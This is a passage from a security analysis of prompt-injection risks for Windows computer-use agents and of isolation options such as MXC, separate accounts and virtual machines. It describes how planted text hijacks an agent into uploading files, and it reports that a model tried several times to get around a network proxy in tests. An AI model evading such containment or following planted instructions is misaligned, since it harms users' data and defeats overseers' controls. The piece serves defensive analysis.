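Sharing narrower folders, with fewer files in them, reduces what a successful attack can take, though it doesn't make the agent any harder to fool. It is the only remedy here whose benefit the user can work out in advance, whichever model the agent uses.

Ana can also split a job so that no agent has both untrusted text and private files. For example, one agent account could have access only to invoices that strangers have sent her, and extract the dates and amounts. She could then check those figures and give only them to a second agent that does her bookkeeping. If she passes on the invoices, or long passages from them, any hidden instructions may reach the second agent too.

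Asking the user for approval before data leaves the PC would interrupt the theft at its most important step. Microsoft describes a prompt for the known folders but not one for uploads. Copilot Actions might have asked for approval, but a hijacked agent is unreliable at identifying which steps are sensitive.

It would be difficult for Windows to request approval reliably. Seip and colleagues explain that a click is harmless in itself, and its effect depends on what is under the pointer. Windows would have to recognise that one click uploads a tax return when the previous 50 only moved between pages. Approval works better if the agent has no general internet access and must send files through a separate tool. That tool can show the user the real file names and the destination, without relying on the agent's description. It should prompt rarely, because people stop reading frequent prompts.

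**Scanning for injections.** Microsoft relies on Defender to detect planted instructions but doesn't seem to have published how many Defender catches. The nearest evidence is a test of the safeguards Anthropic added to its browser agent in 2025. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and adapted as it went. Without the safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%.

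Depending on its quality, a scanner can therefore stop most attacks or make almost no difference, and users can't judge that quality without test results. Malicious instructions are also harder to detect than ordinary malware, because an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had previously been reported to stop every attack. Scanning is worth having, but it isn't a reason to share more folders.

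Letting the agent connect only to the sites a task needs blocks the simplest way to send stolen files out, unless one of those sites accepts uploads from anyone. Something outside the agent has to enforce this limit, because in Anthropic's own tests Opus 5 tried several times to get around a network proxy.

Researchers are also trying to remove the first condition within the agent itself, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans its actions. Seip and colleagues divide the work between two models. The planner decides what to do and controls the mouse, but sees a screenshot that masks everything an outsider could have written. A second model reads the masked parts and can't take any actions.

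But many tasks depend on information in the hidden parts. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. An attacker may have written the post, so the planner can't safely use the name unchecked. Having another model judge the name isn't safe either, because a cleverly written name could influence the judgment. Instead, a component that hasn't processed the post uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, and fixed rules check whether the name matches. An attacker can still make the check fail but can't control which names pass.

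In three sets of tests, no attack succeeded against this design. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, the agent completed 86.2% of one set of tasks. An earlier design that kept its planner from seeing the screen at all completed 18.5%. The planner would never read the hidden instructions in Ana's coffee machine manual, because the system treats any file from the internet as untrusted. At worst, the instructions would probably cause the agent to put the manual in the wrong folder.

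The protection requires the user to list trusted websites and email contacts in advance, and it doesn't cover an attacker who breaks into one of those sites. It also reads the screen through a Linux accessibility interface, so a Windows version would need new work. Until a product offers something similar, users have more control over the second condition than the first, because they can decide which files the agent can open.

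## How strong the separation from the user's account is

The attacker who hid text in Ana's coffee machine manual took only files that she had let the agent open. To take the passwords in her browser as well, the attacker would have to get past the separation between the agent's account and hers, which would require a flaw in Windows, a mistake in MXC, or a setting that gives the agent more access than Ana intended. Microsoft promises to fix only some of these.

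### What Microsoft promises to fix

*Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, a 2018 Microsoft document whose latest listed revision is from October 2024, explains how Microsoft decides whether to service a reported flaw. Servicing means releasing a security update or instructions, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. Microsoft asks whether the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify an update. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to fix the flaw in every supported version of Windows it affects. Otherwise, it will normally only consider a change for a later version.

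A security boundary separates code and data that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft names ten for Windows, and five of them matter most for agents:

| Boundary | What Microsoft says must not happen | Where it applies to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | One user reads or changes another's data without authorisation | Agent workspace, session isolation |
| Session | One logged-on session reads or tampers with another without authorisation | Agent workspace, session isolation |
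| AppContainer | A sandboxed program reaches code or data outside the sandbox, beyond what its capabilities allow | Process isolation |
| Kernel | A program without administrator rights reads or changes the kernel's code or data | All of these |
| Virtual machine | One Hyper-V virtual machine reads or tampers with another | Windows Sandbox, probably micro-VMs |

Microsoft's stated goal for virtual machines mentions only separating them from each other, but the company has also long fixed flaws that let an attacker escape from a virtual machine to the host PC.

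Microsoft also classifies access control lists as a security feature and intends to fix flaws that let an account open a file without explicit permission. The agent workspace therefore relies on several separations that Microsoft already maintains for ordinary users, which is a better starting point than a new mechanism made only for agents.

Microsoft promises to fix flaws in the boundary after somebody finds and reports them, so the boundary could still be broken today. The company also commits to fixes only "where commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to decide otherwise in a particular case.

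### What the promise leaves out

The goals for users and sessions both contain the words "without being authorized". If Ana shares her Documents folder, the agent is authorised to use it, so the goals don't cover what it does there.

Microsoft also doesn't treat the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel as a security boundary, because administrators can turn off security features and remove updates. A developer could lose the kernel boundary by accident. For example, if an old accounting program won't start without administrator rights, the developer might add the agent's account to the Administrators group, and the agent could then change anything on the PC. Adding the account to Hyper-V Administrators, so that the agent can manage virtual machines, is nearly as risky, because Microsoft doesn't promise to keep members of that group from gaining full administrator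 rights.

Another exclusion, covering User Account Control (UAC), adds to the value of a separate account. The first account on a home PC is normally an administrator's. Windows runs that person's programs with reduced rights and shows a UAC prompt before giving a program full rights. Microsoft classes UAC as defence in depth, meaning that it adds some protection but may have known limits, and by default doesn't issue updates to fix ways around the prompt. An agent running under Ana's account might therefore take over the PC with a method that Microsoft knows about and hasn't fixed. A standard account has no administrator rights to unlock, so an attacker who controls one needs an actual vulnerability or an administrator's password to take over the PC.

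Microsoft gives the same lower status to two features that might protect Ana from a malicious file the agent leaves on her desktop. Mark of the Web labels files from the internet so that Windows can warn people before they open them. Controlled Folder Access limits which programs can change files in protected folders. Both are worth having, but Microsoft doesn't count getting around either one as breaking a security boundary.

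### Two statements about different products

In October 2025, Microsoft said that the agent workspace rested on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its servicing criteria. In June 2026, Microsoft wrote in the documentation published with MXC's code that no MXC profile should be treated as a security boundary yet. The second statement can be read as a retreat from the first.

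The October statement was about the agent workspace, and the June statement was about an early preview of MXC, including all its kinds of isolation on three operating systems. Microsoft said it gave the warning because it expected the underlying sandboxes to change and knew of cases in which MXC's developer kit produced policies that allowed too much.

Both statements can be true even where the two products use the same parts of Windows. A session can be a sound boundary while the software that sets it up shares the wrong folder. Whether Microsoft's promise applies depends on where the failure is:

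| What goes wrong | Does the servicing promise apply? |
|---|---|
| A flaw in Windows lets the agent's account read Ana's browser passwords | Yes, if it is severe enough |
| A flaw in Windows lets the agent's session read Ana's clipboard | Yes, if it is severe enough |
| A flaw in Windows lets a program escape from its AppContainer | Yes, if it is severe enough |
| MXC turns a correct request into a policy that allows too much | Unclear |
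| A developer shares all of Documents when the agent needs only Receipts | No |
| A hijacked agent uploads a file that Ana shared with it | No |

The unclear case matters because MXC is partly a library that developers build into their own apps. Ana gets Windows fixes through Windows Update, but she gets library fixes only when the company that makes her agent releases a new version. Microsoft published the first patch release of MXC on 17 October 2026, ten days after version 1.0, and an app whose developer didn't adopt it would have kept the older code.

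Microsoft removed the June warning the day before it released version 1.0, but doesn't seem to have replaced it with a promise. Its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that containment is "designed to prevent" an agent from making a forbidden change. This describes the software's purpose, which is weaker than a commitment from Microsoft to defend a boundary. CodeReport Global also warns developers not to mistake general availability for a security certification.

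The personal notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as protection from a determined attacker, because none of its isolation methods changed when the warning disappeared. According to the notes, GitHub's documentation also presents Copilot's MXC sandbox as a lighter form of isolation. The recommendation is based on documentation, not testing, and may be too cautious for a process container on an up-to-date PC, where the AppContainer promise still covers flaws in Windows itself. But nobody outside Microsoft has published evidence that would justify a stronger claim for MXC as a whole.

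### What the two accounts still share

The user's account and the agent's account have separate files and desktops, but they share the kernel, device drivers and system services. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in any of these can get around the separation.

Programs rely on the kernel for tasks such as opening a file, reserving memory or drawing a window. The kernel handles hundreds of kinds of request and has to check each one correctly. If a faulty check lets a program run its own code inside the kernel, the access control lists no longer protect anything, because the kernel enforces them.

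Drivers let Windows use hardware such as graphics cards, printers and Wi-Fi adapters. Many run inside the kernel, so a flaw in one can be as damaging as a flaw in the kernel. Companies other than Microsoft write most drivers. If a driver for an old gaming mouse accepts dangerous requests from any account, Ana may depend on the mouse's manufacturer for a fix.

System services, such as those that install updates and manage printers, also accept requests from ordinary accounts, and many have more rights than an administrator. An attacker may be able to make one open or replace a protected file without attacking the kernel.

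Suppose the hidden text in the manual makes Ana's agent run a malicious program. If the program then exploits a flaw in a driver or service to gain full control of the PC, which security specialists call elevation of privilege, it can read Ana's profile, watch her desktop and wait for her to log in to her bank. Elevation of privilege is the only step in this attack that requires a flaw in Windows or a driver.

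Inside a virtual machine, the same program would send its requests to a different kernel, with its own drivers and services. An attacker who took control of them would have a copy of Windows that contains none of Ana's files except any she shared. To reach her other files, the program would have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates the virtual machine's hardware. People do find such flaws, but this layer handles far fewer kinds of request than a full copy of Windows, so it has fewer places for a mistake.

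Microsoft makes the same distinction for companies that run several customers' programs on one server. It says in its servicing criteria that Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are not intended for customers who may attack one another, and that those customers need Hyper-V isolation. It adds that normal boundaries still apply to a program running under an unprivileged account in a server container. An agent's session isn't a server container, but it also shares a kernel, so the reason for the advice applies to it too.

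Separate accounts have kept family members out of each other's files on shared PCs for decades, but that record is only partly reassuring because few family members write programs that attack the kernel. An agent that reads strangers' documents and runs code from the internet may run such a program without anyone intending it.

A restricted process can be at least as hard to break out of as a separate account. Process isolation can block a program's access to the part of the kernel that handles on-screen windows, which has been a frequent source of vulnerabilities, but a computer-use agent needs that access. In the June code, MXC also didn't add AppContainer limits to programs in a separate session, so they could probably contact more system services than programs in a process container could. A coding agent that never needs a screen may therefore expose less of Windows to attack in a process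 container, even though it runs under the user's own account.

Microsoft is also trying to make the shared parts safer. Its June 2026 post mentions drivers written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and updates that take effect without a restart. The kernel is still shared, but the Rust drivers should reduce the number of flaws, and the updates should shorten the time attackers have to use them.

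### Counting the flaws

The number of elevation-of-privilege flaws that Microsoft fixes each year gives a rough idea of the problem. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review*, the security company Tenable counted 1,130 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly updates for 2025. It classed 38.3% of them as elevation-of-privilege flaws, which is about 430, or 36 a month. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products, and Windows accounts for many of the flaws but not all.

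These numbers don't give the probability that an agent will escape from its account. Some of the flaws affect only servers or optional features that a home PC doesn't use. Others require the attacker to have particular rights already, or to win a race between two operations that the attacker usually loses. To use any of the flaws, an attacker must also know about it and get suitable code to run in the agent's account.

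The count can also understate the risk, because it leaves out unreported flaws and most flaws in other companies' drivers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works. A higher count in one year may mean that Windows got worse or that more people were looking for flaws.

How soon Ana installs updates matters more than the total number of flaws. Once Microsoft releases an update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a file to see what changed, then attack PCs that don't have the fix. If she installs each month's updates within a few days, most of the 430 flaws are never useful against her agent's account. Dozens of published flaws may be available to attackers at once if she waits until the summer.

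### What independent researchers have examined

Holmwood's reading of the MXC source code, for the security company Origin, is the most detailed independent assessment of the design. Holmwood didn't try to break out of the isolation, and states at the start that the assessment documents how Microsoft built it, "not whether it holds".

Some of Holmwood's findings suggest careful work on MXC. It sometimes has to start a Windows helper program or load a Windows library, and an attacker might try to substitute a fake one. MXC therefore takes these files only from the protected Windows system folder. An attacker can't change where MXC looks for the helper by altering environment variables, and so can't use that method to make MXC fall back on weaker file protection.

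Other findings show that MXC was unfinished in June. Microsoft's developers had noted in code comments that the connections between the PC and Windows Sandbox were unencrypted and that somebody should check whether this was a problem. The filter that stops apps from sharing whole drives with an agent recognised only some ways of writing a path, though an app could get past it only by deliberately using one of the others. Holmwood also distinguished limits that the kernel enforces from those that work only if a program cooperates, such as proxy settings, which a hostile program could ignore. The developers had themselves described most of these weaknesses in the code.

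Holmwood couldn't examine session isolation as fully because the agent's rights depend on a Windows component that Microsoft hadn't yet released. No one can tell from the public code whether Windows creates the account safely.

People responded to the October release with more opinions than tests. The notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* summarise a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, where one person claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. Another had "approximately zero confidence" in the code because its documentation read as if an AI model had been told to make things work at any cost. A third counted about 350,000 lines of Rust, and somebody replied that at least half were comments or tests. A large new program is more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes, but its size doesn't show that any particular limit fails.

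A more useful argument from the same discussion was that developers find it hard to set up sandboxes consistently, so they shouldn't write their own. If that's right, MXC should be compared with the sandbox an agent's developer would otherwise have written, or with no sandbox at all. Millward quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that new kinds of agents would be a "nonstarter" without MXC. Nvidia builds its own agent software on MXC, and Huang was speaking at Microsoft's event, so his remark is better evidence of commercial support than of security.

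There seem to be no published audits, confirmed vulnerabilities or conference talks about the security of MXC, isolation sessions or agent accounts. MXC 1.0 is two months old and the agent workspace apparently never left preview, so this may only mean that few people have looked for flaws.

### Nine flaws in another separate account

Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related Windows feature called Administrator Protection, Microsoft's attempt to replace User Account Control (UAC) with a security boundary it can defend. When a person approves an administrative task, Windows runs the program under a separate, hidden administrator account that it manages. Like an agent's account, this account has its own profile and registry settings, so ordinary programs can't tamper with them before the approved program runs.

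James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, studied the feature while it was in preview. In *Bypassing Windows Administrator Protection* (2026), Forshaw reported nine ways to gain administrator rights without the person's approval. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the official release and the rest in security updates.

Five of the nine flaws involved UI Access, a privilege that lets accessibility tools such as screen readers control the windows of more powerful programs. These flaws are less relevant to an agent with its own session because its desktop is separate from the user's, whereas under Administrator Protection, programs from both accounts appear on one desktop.

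Another flaw arose because Administrator Protection created logon sessions in a new way, which made several existing Windows behaviours dangerous in combination. Some of these behaviours were years old, and none had caused known harm separately. MXC's session isolation could face a similar risk because it also relies on a new Windows component to create accounts and sessions, and it does so at the request of apps without administrator rights. Although Windows accounts have been in use for a long time, that component could still contain mistakes, or older parts of Windows could handle it incorrectly.

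The direction of attack also differs. Forshaw tried to get from a person's ordinary programs to an administrator account that Windows had deliberately linked to that person. A hijacked agent would try to get from a standard account to the account of an unrelated user, who may be in another session. The nine flaws show that one skilled researcher can find many ways around a sensible design before its release, but none of them is evidence that an agent can reach the user's account. No similar study of agent accounts seems to be public.

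The fixes are encouraging, though. Microsoft had left many UAC bypasses unfixed because it never promised to defend UAC. Once it treated the new separation as a boundary, it fixed every bypass that Forshaw reported. A clear statement that MXC's session isolation is also a boundary would help users more than removing a warning.

### An account of its own or a virtual machine

People who favour a separate account can point out that most agent failures don't involve a Windows vulnerability. The agent makes a mistake, or follows planted instructions using the access it already has. A separate account removes Ana's browser logins from that access, so an attacker needs a vulnerability to reach them. Many attackers who send the same document to thousands of people won't have one, or won't want to risk revealing it.

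Convenience also affects security, because Ana is more likely to keep using protection that starts quickly and works with her installed apps. If the only safe option were a virtual machine that she had to set up and install programs in, she might run the agent under her own account instead.

A virtual machine is most justified when the agent will run code that nobody has checked. An attacker who wrote that code doesn't need to get the agent to do anything unusual, because running the code is the task. A single flaw in a component that the workspace shares with the rest of the system could expose the whole PC, and the user might have to reinstall Windows before trusting it again.

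Microsoft accepts part of this argument, since it said it added micro-VMs because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. The case for accounts assumes that an attacker must bring a prepared exploit, and the models' growing ability weakens that assumption. A capable agent that has been hijacked, or is just trying hard to finish its task, might look for a flaw itself and adapt its attempts to the PC it is running on.

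The arrangements differ in what an attacker who already controls the agent would still need to steal the passwords in Ana's browser:

| Where the agent runs | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|
| Under Ana's account, without containment | Nothing more, in most cases |
| In a process container under her account | A Windows flaw that the container can reach, or a policy that allows too much |
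| In its own account and session | A flaw in the shared kernel, a driver or a service, or a mistake in the permissions |
| In a virtual machine on her PC | A flaw in the hypervisor or simulated hardware, or a shared folder that contains the passwords |
| On a Cloud PC | A separate way into her own PC |

The table applies only if neither Ana nor the developer has given the agent her passwords. It doesn't cover connectors that run in her own session, which could give the agent the data even if Windows has no flaw.

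A separate account is much safer than running the agent as the user for tasks like sorting downloads or entering receipts, and sharing fewer files will usually protect Ana more than adding a hypervisor. A virtual machine is the better choice for unchecked code. It is also better, even for tasks that look routine, if the rest of the PC holds something unusually valuable, such as a company's signing keys or patients' records.

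Permissions for a virtual machine need the same care. Hyperlight, one of MXC's two kinds of micro-VM, can make folders on the PC directly available to the code inside, so a policy that shares Documents gives that code access to the folder too. Microsoft's criteria also don't specify whether its promise about Hyper-V covers mistakes in the extra software that MXC's micro-VMs use.

Developers should also decide what happens when the chosen protection isn't available. CodeReport Global advises them to make the app stop in that case, and notes that MXC's basic check for a supported PC doesn't confirm every individual limit. An app that switches from a virtual machine to a process container without telling Ana would give her weaker separation than she agreed to, when she had reason to want the stronger one.
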